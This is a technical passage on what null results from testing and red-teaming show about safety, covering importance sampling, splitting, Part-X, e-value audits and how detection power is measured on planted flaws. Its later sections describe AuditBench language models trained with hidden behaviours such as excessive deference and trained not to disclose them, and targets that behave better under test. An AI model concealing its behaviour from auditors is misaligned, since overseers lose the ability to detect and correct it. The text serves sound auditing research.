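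The February 2026 report sets out a plan to test the proposal that the bias is negligible once as many species have appeared exactly once as exactly twice. For 1,000 equally likely species under random sampling, this happens after about 2,000 tests, when around 271 species have appeared once, 271 twice, and 135 not at all. Real program behaviours are far from equally likely, and this point could easily come before a narrow gate opens. The experiments will compare greybox and blackbox campaigns from the same seeds, and will use generated programs in which the amount of reachable code is known. The plan was fixed in advance, and there are no results yet.

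### What would count as coverage in a neural network?

All of these estimates depend on a sensible list of species. In ordinary software, the program's branches can serve as the species. A vision network has no such branches, so a single image covers practically all the code and a second image adds no new species.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Their tool searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made similar networks disagree. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified existing attack algorithms to increase neuron coverage as well. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the network's answers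 towards fewer classes. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. It doesn't directly test whether the measure can estimate residual risk, but the arithmetic of Good–Turing gives reasons to doubt that too.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each exceeds its threshold on at least 1% of images. After 2,000 random images, almost certainly every neuron has done so more than once. Then $f_1$ is zero, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next image activates a new neuron is also zero. The rule of three still allows a failure rate of 1 in 670, because an image on which the network misses a car may activate the same neurons as one on which it succeeds.

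Finer species cause the opposite problem. If a species is a full pattern of active and inactive neurons, 1,000 neurons allow $2^{1000}$ patterns, and nearly every image may have its own pattern. Then $f_1$ is close to $n$, and the estimated discovery probability stays near 1 however long the testing continues.

A useful list would have to lie between these extremes, and its rare species would have to be informative about undiscovered violations. For the braking controller, species could be combinations of brightness, position and stopping distance. For a language model, they might be kinds of request paired with kinds of answer. The tester chooses the list, so two testers with different lists would get different estimates from the same clean record. A tester could check a list by using it on networks with known faults and comparing the estimate made before the first violation with how often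 violations then appeared.

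## Which methods allow a valid conclusion from an adaptive search?

Estimating a failure rate from an adaptive search that found no violations requires knowing how likely each test was to find one. Some methods get this information by recording the probability with which they drew each input. Others assume a limit on how fast the safety margin can change between tests or fit a statistical model of the margin, and a recent family treats the search as a series of bets. Each method adds an assumption that plain counting does not need, and any conclusion drawn from a null result is only as reliable as that assumption.

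### Sampling dangerous cases often and weighting them down

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution chosen to produce many violations, called the proposal, and then corrects for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in operation and $g(x)$ its probability under the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is a violation}].$$

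Suppose 1 real drive in 1,000 has a car in the middle of a dim road, and the braking controller collides in 1 in 100 of those drives and nowhere else, so the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the engineers draw dim-road scenes half the time, they weight each one by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 10,000 drives they see about 50 collisions, and the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/10{,}000 = 10^{-5}$, which matches the true rate. With ordinary random sampling, they would need about 5 million drives to see 50 collisions.

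Importance sampling can require far fewer runs than ordinary random sampling when failures are rare. For a given relative accuracy, the number of ordinary random runs needed grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the failure rate. With a well-designed proposal distribution, it grows only like a power of $\log(1/\mu)$ (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*). Going from a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ multiplies the number of ordinary runs by 10,000 but only doubles $\log(1/\mu)$.

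Importance sampling measures a failure rate with few samples when violations turn up, but when none do, it only improves the bound for the scenes that the proposal favours. If the same 10,000 drives contain no collision, the 5,000 dim-road drives put the failure rate within those scenes below 6 in 10,000, so those scenes add at most 6 in 10 million to the overall rate. But the other 5,000 drives bound the rate everywhere else at 6 in 10,000, so the overall bound can be no better than that. Ten thousand ordinary drives without a collision would have given a bound of 3 in 10,000.

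### When the proposal misses the failures

Suppose the controller also collides whenever the sun is low and directly ahead, which happens in 1 drive in 1,000, and that the proposal never draws such scenes. The engineers still get an estimate near 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%, although the true rate is about 100 times higher. If the controller has only the low-sun flaw, every term in the sum is zero, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero.

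A proposal that gives low-sun scenes a tiny probability instead of none is hardly better. If that probability is 1 in a million, 99% of runs of 10,000 draws include no low-sun scenes and give estimates that are far too low. In the other 1%, a single collision with a weight of 1,000 produces an estimate of 10%. The average over many runs is the correct 0.1%, but almost no single run gives an estimate near it. Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks can fail to reveal this kind of underestimate when the system is a black box.

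The repair is to reserve part of the budget for draws from the operational distribution. Before each test, the engineers could use a random number to decide, with probability 0.2, to draw an ordinary drive. Otherwise the search picks the drive in any way it likes. Whatever has happened so far, the next test then has at least a $0.2\mu$ chance of being a violation, so the probability of 10,000 clean tests is at most

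$$(1-0.2\mu)^{10{,}000}.$$

Setting this equal to 5% gives $\mu = 5 \times 2.996/10{,}000$, or 0.15%. Counting only the 2,000 or so ordinary drives gives the same figure, $2.996/2{,}000$. The search doesn't have to use a fixed proposal, or even one that someone could write down. The derivation therefore works for falsifiers, human testers and greybox fuzzers, provided the engineers choose the number of tests in advance and don't let the search's findings influence the reserved draws.

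Reserving 10% gives a bound of 0.3%, and reserving half gives 0.06%. All of these are worse than the 0.03% from 10,000 ordinary drives, because the guided tests don't improve the bound. The guided tests can still be more valuable. In the example with two gates, where a collision happens once in a million random drives, 2,000 ordinary drives have a 0.2% chance of finding one. A searcher who spends the other 8,000 drives as before misses it only about 0.3% of the time. So mixed sampling lets the engineers make a modest claim that violations are rare and report separately that a strong search found none.

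### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal, only a score for how close each input comes to a violation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Let $s(x)$ be a score that is zero or more when input $x$ violates the specification, and choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. Then

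$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The algorithm starts with, for example, 1,000 inputs from the stated distribution and keeps the 100 that come closest to a violation. It copies those until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the current level. It then keeps the best 100 of the new set and repeats the process. About a tenth of the inputs in each round reach the next level, so six rounds are enough to reach a level with a probability of one in a million.

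If there are no violations, the rounds would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a threshold $P_{\min}$ and report zero. With $P_{\min} = 10^{-9}$ and ten random moves per copy, reaching the threshold takes about 91,000 runs of the network. Random testing would need 3 billion runs without a violation to bound the failure rate at that level.

The two results don't mean the same thing, however. Webb and colleagues point out that the algorithm's estimate could only have fallen further if it had continued, but the true failure rate can be much higher than the estimate. Suppose violations form a small region that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the inputs, and the score doesn't rise near it. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 starting inputs lands in that region. If none does, the surviving inputs gather where the score is highest elsewhere,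 and the algorithm reports zero even though the true failure rate is 100,000 times $P_{\min}$. Inception-v3's isolated mistake in the braking study is the kind of failure that could be missed this way. A null result from splitting is therefore good evidence where the score rises gradually towards every violation.

Webb and colleagues' motivating example is a network that tells an unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid a collision, with ten specified properties. They report that their method could emulate formal verification on benchmark problems and also ran on larger networks. They prefer splitting to importance sampling because importance sampling works poorly on inputs with many dimensions. For example, if a proposal is off by 10% on each of 100 independent inputs, its weights can be off by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

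Arief and colleagues later used samples from methods like this one in a second stage. They train a neural-network classifier to draw a deliberately large boundary around the violating inputs, then apply importance sampling to everything inside it. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate that becomes looser, but stays correct, if the classifier is poor. The guarantee that no violation lies outside the boundary requires a condition called orthogonal monotonicity, meaning roughly that pushing any input in the "worse" direction can never turn a violation into a pass. That is plausible for speed but fails for the other car's position across the road, because AlexNet's misses lay mostly in the middle.

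### A grid fine enough to prove absence

The methods described so far bound or estimate a failure rate. With a strong enough assumption about smoothness, a finite number of tests can establish that no violation exists.

Suppose every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the stopping distance changes by at most $L$ metres per unit of any one input, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If we test the controller on a grid with $k$ evenly spaced points along each of $d$ inputs, every untested drive is within $1/(2k)$ of its nearest grid point in each input, so its stopping distance differs from the one at that point by at most $dL/(2k)$ metres. If the car stops with more room than that at every grid point, it never collides.

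For two inputs, speed and starting distance, take $L = 20$ and $k = 10$. The allowance is then $2 \times 20/20$, or 2 metres. If all 100 grid drives end more than 2 metres short of the other car, there are no collisions at any speed or distance in the range. Dijkstra's remark does not apply, because the smoothness limit covers the infinitely many untested combinations, as his argument from structure would have.

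The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, $d$. Ten points per dimension make 100 tests in two dimensions and $10^{10}$ in ten, which would take about 116 days at 1,000 simulated drives a second. Keeping the allowance fixed takes even more tests, because it also grows with $d$. In ten dimensions, ten points per dimension require a clearance of 10 metres, and reducing that to 2 metres takes 50 points per dimension, or about $10^{17}$ tests. For the camera pictures in the braking study, a grid with ten points per dimension has $10^{1{,}800{,}000}$ points.

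The assumption is also hard to justify for a learned system. In the braking study, robustness jumped where the network switched from missing the other car to seeing it. A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer can make the vehicle's margin jump where its answer changes, and then no finite $L$ is correct.

Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives an upper bound on $L$ for a network's raw output. Ten layers that each at most double a difference give a limit of 1,024, which is valid but may be hundreds of times larger than any slope that occurs. Estimating $L$ from samples gives smaller numbers, but the steepest slope may lie between the samples. Webb and colleagues describe a method that estimated a lower limit on how much an image must change before a network misclassifies it. Its estimates were often larger than a change already known to cause a misclassification.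 A grid search that finds no counterexample is therefore not a proof if $L$ was estimated from samples.

### Modelling the margin between the tests

A fixed worst-case slope is wasteful when the margin varies quickly in some places and slowly in others. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) instead learn how the margin behaves in each part of the input space. They aim to attach a probability to a falsifier's null result.

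Their tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at untried points from its values at tried ones. Each prediction comes with a variance, which is zero at the tested points and grows with distance from them. Part-X works as follows:

1. It tests points spread across a region (30 in the main experiment) and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values.
2. It adds tests where the model gives the best prospect of a lower robustness than any found so far.
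3. From the model it calculates the lowest and highest robustness that are plausible anywhere in the region. If the lowest is above zero, it classifies the region as satisfying the specification, and if the highest is below zero, as violating it.
4. If neither holds, it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each half.

Classified regions continue to receive some tests, and Part-X reopens a region if its model no longer supports the verdict. The search ends when the budget is gone or when every region has a verdict or is too small to cut. The estimated violating volume is then

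$$\hat V = \frac{1}{v(S)}\int_S \mathbf{1}[Q_\delta(x) < 0]\,dx,$$

where $S$ is the input space, $v(S)$ its volume, and $Q_\delta(x)$ a chosen quantile of the robustness that the model predicts at $x$.

Adaptive choice of tests does little harm here, because the model predicts from the tested points and does not require them to be chosen at random. For the same reason, Part-X can use another falsifier's log to estimate a volume without running new tests. However, the volume equals a failure rate only if every input is equally likely in use. If the violating region is tiny but contains common driving conditions, the failure rate can be far higher than the volume.

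### Part-X on a simulated F-16

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified simulation of the F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the specification required the altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times for each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with uniform random testing.

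| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a violation | Random series with a violation | Estimated violating volume, per million | Upper limit, per million | Smallest margin Part-X found (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.89 | 12.0 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.34 | 9.26 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.06 | 8.77 | 0.06 |
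| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | none given | 61.7 |

The last three rows are all null results, and a report that gave only that outcome would describe them identically. At 2,338.5 feet, the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch in the worst case, and the model's estimate of the violating volume was still about 3 in a million. At 2,400 feet, it cleared the ground by more than 60 feet. Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,350 feet inconclusive because the interval for the volume includes zero, and they let the engineer decide whether the remaining volume is tolerable.

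Part-X also found violations more than twice as often as the random series, with a fiftieth of the tests. This comparison assumes 250,000 simulations in each random series, because the volumes those series found at 2,338 feet, about 2 in a million, make sense only with that number.

The estimates near the boundary look less reliable. At 2,338.5 feet, the 50 random series would add up to 12.5 million simulations without a violation. The rule of three then bounds the volume at 0.24 per million, while Part-X estimates 3.06. If Part-X were right, the random tests should have hit the region about 38 times. Its estimate was the same at the 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles, so the models appear to have assigned almost no uncertainty to violations that do not exist or are far rarer than predicted. The error was on the cautious side here, but the method does not ensure that. The upper limit of 8.77 per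 million measures how much the estimate varied between runs of Part-X, so it leaves out any error that all the runs share.

### What the guarantee assumes

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. The proofs assume that the input space is bounded, that the robustness is bounded and smooth within pieces of the space, and that the first tests give a model that passes cross-validation. They also assume that the parameters controlling how quickly the Gaussian process varies are known, but in practice the software estimates them from the same tests. Smoothness within pieces is a much weaker requirement than a single Lipschitz constant, and it allows jumps. But if a narrow violating island falls between the tests in one region, nothing in the data will make the model vary quickly there, and it will classify the region as safe.

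The limits are also weak at realistic sample sizes. For a region with $n$ tests, the permitted chance of error is

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n},$$

where $P$ is a probability taken from the fitted model and $\alpha$ is the chosen level of significance. With $n = 40$ and both $P$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05, this is $14.37/40$, or 36%. The theorem multiplies $1-\delta$ over the regions, so for ten such regions it guarantees the result with a probability of at least $0.64^{10}$, or about 1%. Part-X's estimates may well be much better than that, as its tests on standard mathematical functions mostly suggest. An engineer who uses a null result from Part-X is nevertheless relying on the Gaussian processes fitting well, and hardly at all on the theorem. The F-16 had three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave larger numbers of inputs to future work.

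### Bets that stay fair however the tests are chosen

The last family assumes nothing about smoothness. It extends the betting game that Hsu and Shekhar use for language models to cases where the tester also chooses which questions to ask. Its central object is the e-process. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, define it as a running score that is never negative, averages at most 1 at the start and, if the hypothesis under test is true, is never expected to rise. The tester's money in that game is an example. In Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, the money after test $t$ is

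$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is a result that averages zero if the system works as intended, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which may depend on everything seen before test $t$.

Ville's inequality, which limited the chance of a twentyfold gain in that game, holds for every e-process $E_t$:

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 1 time in 20, the average final sum would exceed $20 \times 1/20 = 1$, which no strategy can achieve at fair odds. This holds however the gambler chooses the next bet, so the argument remains valid for adaptive tests. Wald's likelihood ratio is also an e-process.

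Bharti and colleagues apply this to several groups at once, such as the X-rays, CT scans and other images that one medical model reads. The usual method keeps a separate account for each group and raises the alarm threshold in proportion to the number of groups. With ten groups and a 5% error, one account must reach 200. Averaging the ten accounts and waiting for 20 is never slower, because a single account at 200 brings the average to 20. If the groups' results are independent, the accounts can also be multiplied, and ten accounts at 1.35 each are enough. Multiplying works badly when one group fails and the other nine accounts are losing money.

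### The model's null and the auditor's null

These groups are fixed in advance, but a red-teamer looks for a weak spot without knowing where it is. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) covers that case with two opposing hypotheses. It defines a failure mode as a subgroup $S$ that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of inputs and on which the system's average score $V(S)$ is below a target $q$.

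- The model's null says that there are no failure modes, so $V(S) \ge q$ for every large enough subgroup $S$.
- The auditor's null says that the auditor will have found one by test $m$. Formally, from some test $\tau \le m$ onwards, every subgroup $S_t$ that the auditor picks has $V(S_t) < q$.

Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a failure mode. Rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed this audit.

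Suppose the target is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroups score only 65%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by $0.35/0.15 = 2.33$, and each correct one by $0.65/0.85 = 0.76$. Four wrong answers in a row take it past 20, as do 8 wrong answers out of 20. If the null is true, every subgroup scores at least 85%, so the auditor can't gain on average by switching between them. But if a subgroup fails by scoring 80%, the money still tends to shrink, and the auditor might never raise an alarm however long the testing continues. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the predicted score adapt to earlier answers.

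A slow start can also leave the auditor with almost no money. After 30 correct answers, about 0.0003 units remain, and it takes 14 wrong answers in a row to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it is still unspent when the auditor finds a weak spot. If the stake is spread evenly over 250 starting points, it takes only nine wrong answers in a row to reach 20.

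### Why a pass has to wait

Zhou and colleagues prove that before test $m$, no valid procedure can pass a system with a probability above its own error rate, even if the auditor has found no failures. Suppose $m$ is 40 and the auditor has found nothing after 20 tests. An auditor who will find a failure mode at test 35 would have the same record. The auditor's null hypothesis is true in that case, so a procedure that passes the system based on this record would be wrong too often.

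At test $m$, the auditor opens a second account and starts betting that the subgroups now meet the target. If the auditor bets on a score of 95% against a target of 85%, each correct answer multiplies the money by $0.95/0.85$, or 1.12, and each wrong one divides it by 3. The earliest possible pass is at test 66, after 27 correct answers in a row. Each wrong answer takes about ten more correct ones to offset.

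Such a pass rejects only the claim that every subgroup the auditor chose from test $m$ onwards was failing. The auditor may never have tested a failing subgroup.

Concluding that the system has no failure modes requires a further condition, which Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. Whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices must eventually settle on subgroups that score below $q$. They show that, as $m$ grows without limit, passing such an audit becomes equivalent to having no failure modes. Several strategies meet the condition, including random sampling combined with a model that learns where the scores are low, and bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against returning to promising ones. But the theorem gives no value of $m$ at which the conclusion becomes safe, so a consistent auditor may still be far from finding an existing failure mode after 40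 tests.

The definition of a failure mode also leaves out small flaws. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, a flaw that makes every answer wrong on 1 input in 1,000 lowers the score of any large enough subgroup by at most 2 percentage points. The definition therefore suits checking the quality of medical summaries much better than checking for rare and catastrophic harm. The usual minimum for rare events still applies, so passing with a target of 99.9% takes at least 2,995 correct answers from test $m$ on. The auditor must also draw inputs from each subgroup in the proportions of real use. If a language model writes the test cases instead, Zhou and colleagues say that the conclusion applies to the population that the generator produces.

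### Weak auditors that passed flawed systems

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the right and wrong answers so that they knew the true scores. Biology and physics always met the target of 85%. Chemistry scored 25–40% in the worst version, 50–75% and 60–77% in two milder ones, and 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with $m$ set to 40, and they repeated every setting 100 times.

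An auditor who already knew the weak spot could detect it in as few as 15–25 questions. Among auditors without that knowledge, the adaptive one found failure modes far more often. After every answer, it retrained a small set of neural networks to predict where the system would do badly. Auditors with a plan fixed beforehand, such as sampling evenly across known groups, had little power and often passed systems that had a failure mode.

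For example, if chemistry scores 70% and the other two subjects 95%, an auditor who divides the questions equally sees about 87% correct answers, which is above the target because two-thirds of the questions are about subjects that are fine. The auditor's null is therefore false, and rejecting it is correct. The model's null is false as well. The procedure's 5% error limit covers only the rejection of a true hypothesis, so a weak auditor can pass a flawed system any number of times without violating it. Limiting those passes requires a separate measure of the auditor's strength. When there was no failure mode, all the methods passed the system at high rates, but the adaptive auditors needed considerably more questions. Zhou and colleagues regard the extra questions as a good sign, because a better auditor keeps finding harder cases.

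The second experiment audited a real language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems or drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes for 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement was below the 83% target in 11 of the 28 categories, which a test of the average alone would have missed. Agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories and was lowest for the flag for high-priority patients, such as homeless people ready for discharge or suspected victims of abuse.

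The adaptive auditor was not told any category's accuracy, but it still sampled the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. The most flexible betting procedure, which adapted its predicted score and spread its stake over starting points, rejected the model's null most often and after the fewest notes. Only an auditor told in advance which categories were weak did better.

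## How much does a null result depend on the strength of the search?

The weak auditors in Zhou and colleagues' experiments passed flawed systems without breaking any statistical rule. To distinguish such a pass from a meaningful one, testers need to know how often their search succeeds against unsafe systems and how often it reports success against acceptable ones.

### Two success rates

Take one campaign as a single trial. Let $q_1$ be the probability that it reports a violation when the system is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports one when the system is acceptable. If $n$ independent campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio (unsafe to acceptable) is

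$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

This is the benchmark formula with campaigns in place of prompts. It explains why a high attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer from a model, isn't enough to show how strong a null result is as evidence. Kaur gives the example of a red team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and also against 90% of acceptable ones. The ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so its null results provide no evidence, however many there are. If the team still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 85% of acceptable ones, each null result has a ratio of 0.67, and five together have a ratio of 0.13. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single null result has a ratio of 0.11, which is slightly stronger evidence than those five together.

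A search can report a false counterexample in an acceptable system because its judge is wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for authorised attacks on computer systems, describes red-teaming software that reported many successful jailbreaks. People who read the answers found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The study estimates that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most such software flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless replies. At that rate, a search that collects ten harmless replies would raise at least one false alarm about 97% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{10}$), so it would rarely return a null result even for a perfectly safe model. The remedy is to check every alarm, by reading the answer or replaying the run, before counting it.

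Real violations can also raise $q_0$ if "acceptable" means that violations are rare. Suppose a falsifier finds a collision in 99% of controllers that crash once in 1,000 drives and in 98% of those that crash once in 100,000. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.02, so it only halves the odds that the controller is the worse kind. If the claim is that no violation exists, any real collision makes the controller unacceptable, so only false alarms contribute to $q_0$.

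Kaur considers $q_0$ harder to estimate than $q_1$ and recommends using an upper limit for it, which errs towards understating the evidence. The exact value of $q_0$ often matters little. With $q_1$ at 90%, raising $q_0$ from 0 to 30% only moves the ratio from 0.10 to 0.14. But the exact value matters a great deal when $q_0$ is close to $q_1$.

### Measuring the search on planted flaws

Testers measure $q_1$ with positive controls, which are systems known to contain violations. Few teams have enough of these, so they usually plant flaws. A colleague changes a working system so that it breaks the specification in some situations, then gives it to the searchers without telling them what changed. The share of planted flaws they find estimates $q_1$. Unmodified copies, mixed in with the others, give an estimate of $q_0$. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that would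 serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

Software engineers were studying a related quantity, which they called testability, by the early 1990s. It is the probability that a faulty program fails a randomly chosen test, and one way to estimate it was to insert artificial faults and count how often the program's output changed. If testability is at least 1 in 1,000, a faulty program passes 4,000 random tests with a probability of at most $0.999^{4000}$, or 1.8%, so passing them all is good evidence that the program has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini pointed out that high testability is not always desirable, because a program that readily reveals its faults in testing may also fail more often in use. Testability depends on the program and the test distribution, while $q_1$ also depends on the searcher's skill.

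Suppose a team finds 18 of 20 planted violations, then searches the target system with the same effort and finds none. If the team raises no false alarms, the null result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which would lower the probability that the target has a flaw from 50% to about 9%.

But 20 flaws give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%. At the lower end, the team misses 32% of flaws, and the probability that the target has one falls only to 0.32/1.32, or about 24%. At the upper end, it falls to about 1%. If we treat every detection rate as equally likely beforehand, the average miss rate is 3/22 and the probability is 12%.

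Even if the search found all 20 planted flaws, the lower end of the interval would be 83%, which gives a probability of about 14% that the target has a flaw. Finding 90 of 100 gives almost the same lower end (82%) and a probability of 15%. So a team that wants to claim a very low probability of a flaw has to plant many more than 20, or start with good reasons to think that the target is sound.

### A blinded test of an auditor

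Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a careful test of this kind. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months, using public data from a large trial, and then made three flawed copies of each. Every flaw did one of three things:

- It lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
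- It added an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models for predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had planted flaws, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models.

Those 72 runs count as only 24 trials, because the three runs on each model always gave the same result. All three found the flaw in 23 of the flawed models, and none found it in the other. Liu and Yang therefore give an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

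This agreement also shows how the exponent $n$ in the formula can mislead. With a detection rate of 69/72, the formula gives three null results a ratio of $(1/24)^3$, or 0.00007, if there are no false alarms. But a flaw that escaped one run escaped the other two, so three null results are worth no more than one, and the ratio stays at 1/24, or about 0.04. In general, if flaws of type $j$ make up a share $w_j$ of all flaws, and each campaign finds them with probability $q_j$, the chance that $n$ campaigns all miss is

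$$\sum_j w_j(1-q_j)^n.$$

This never falls below the share of flaws that the search cannot find at all, however large $n$ becomes. Repeating a search mostly lowers the chance of missing a flaw that it could find.

The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, which had no planted flaw. If any reported problem counts as a success, $q_0$ is 88%, and a run that reports nothing has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.042/0.125, or one third. Liu and Yang had a program check each report against the model. The first problem on the auditor's list passed the check in only 6 of the 24 runs on clean models, while the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. If only a confirmed first problem counts as a success, the ratio for a null result is at most (4/72)/(18/24), or 0.07, which is more than four times as strong as evidence. That counting rule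 was fitted to the data after the fact, so it would probably do less well on new models. The clean models may also have real problems, since many of the reports that failed the check described small jumps that were actually there.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

A null result probably depends on the strength of the search in most cases. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the flaws in their test were large and that the prompt named the three kinds to look for. An auditor looking for flaws left by training would not be told the kinds in advance. Even with this help, the auditor missed the smallest reversal, which reversed an effect of 0.29 on the model's scale (log-odds). The other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Liu and Yang's script for these three kinds found all 24 flaws, but there is no evidence that it would find a flaw of a fourth kind.

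How a behaviour is planted also affects how often a search finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. An AI investigator questioned each model and named ten candidate behaviours. With one set of tools, it named the right behaviour in 58.0% of runs. The rates were 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups of models trained on documents. The average for the two groups trained on conversations was therefore $(4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6)/2$, or about 31%.

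A team that planted flaws only with documents would measure $q_1$ at about 85%. If the team started from even odds and had no false alarms, a null result would then lower the probability of a hidden behaviour to 13%. If the target had acquired its behaviour the way the other models did, the correct probability would be 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the investigator always names ten candidates and so never strictly returns a null result.

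Many of the models initially disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked about it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic and trained all of the models not to disclose it, which made them harder to audit.

The natural flaws still present in a finished system are also the ones that earlier searches missed, so they may be harder to find than planted ones. Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws, and a search campaign finds each of 50 easy ones with 90% probability and each of 50 hard ones with 10% probability. After one campaign and a round of repairs, about 5 easy and 45 hard flaws remain, so the next campaign will find about 9 of the 50 on average, or 18%. A test using planted flaws with the original mix would have estimated the detection rate at 50%.

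Whoever plants the flaws can compensate by choosing subtle ones. If the planted flaws are harder to find than the natural ones, the measured detection rate is a cautious underestimate. But if the target recognises tests and behaves better in them than in use, the true $q_1$ is lower than the positive control suggests. At the extreme, someone can hide a flaw so that no feasible black-box search finds it. For example, the flaw could appear only when the input contains a secret 128-bit code, which a trillion random guesses would hit with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$.

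### Different searchers miss different systems

Researchers can also compare searches on the same systems without planting flaws. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compares four falsifiers on a benchmark of industrial control problems, such as cruise control and fuel control. Each problem had a conventional controller and one or more neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. Each falsifier had 30 runs per controller, with up to 300 simulations per run. The table shows how many of each falsifier's 30 runs found a violation, with the names of the training methods in brackets.

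| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, network (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, network (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, network (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

For each of the four falsifiers, there was a controller on which it failed in all 30 runs but another falsifier succeeded. An engineer who used only Nelder–Mead on the conventional fuel controller, or only SOAR on the PPO network, could have reported 30 null results in a row. These results are better seen as an illustration of the "no free lunch" theorem in optimisation than as a proof of it. Song and colleagues write that they prove it, but the theorem is a mathematical statement about averages over all possible problems.

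The second row shows that a small number of runs can easily miss a violation. The DDPG cruise controller has one, but only 2 of 120 runs found it. If the engineers had run each falsifier once, the chance of finding it would have been about $1 - (29/30)^2$, or 7%, so four null results would have been almost no evidence that the controller had no violations. None of the 120 runs found a violation in the DDPG fuel controller. It may have none or one that these four tools cannot find, and running the same tools more times would be a poor way to find out which.

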